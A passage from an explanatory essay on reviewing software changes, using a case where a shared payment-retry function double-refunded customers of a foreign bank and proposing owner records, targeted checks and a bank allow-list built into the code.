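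| After release | The head of the payments team | Whether the condition still holds when a bank or the code changes | Whom she warned, and who replied | She can disable the function for every team |

The developer's check differs from the tests that the agent wrote. Camargo makes the same distinction with an example about student enrolment. A test may show that the retry code runs, but the university needs evidence that retrying doesn't enrol or charge a student twice.

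The developer's and reviewer's tests would both have passed with the shop's own bank. Their main effect would have been to make somebody write the condition down. The foreign bank would then have failed the same test before the launch. If the bulk-refund team had skipped that test, the double-refund alarm could have alerted operations after the first few customers instead of several hundred.

All this might take three hours per change, which is too long for a spelling correction. At 200 changes a week it would take 600 hours, but only 30 if the shop reserved it for the ten changes that moved money or that other teams were going to reuse. The shop should also assign each duty to a job rather than a person, and say who takes over when someone leaves. Otherwise the list of owners will go out of date, as Amazon's wiki did.

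The arrangement is weakest when another team reuses the function. A team in a hurry may never open the record, and the payments team may not hear that its function has a new user. The payments team could therefore build the condition into the code, so that the function retries requests only to banks on a list maintained by the head of the team. When the foreign bank was slow to answer, the function would then have sent only one request and reported that the bank was not on the list. The bulk-refund team would have had a failed refund to investigate, but no customer would have been refunded twice.
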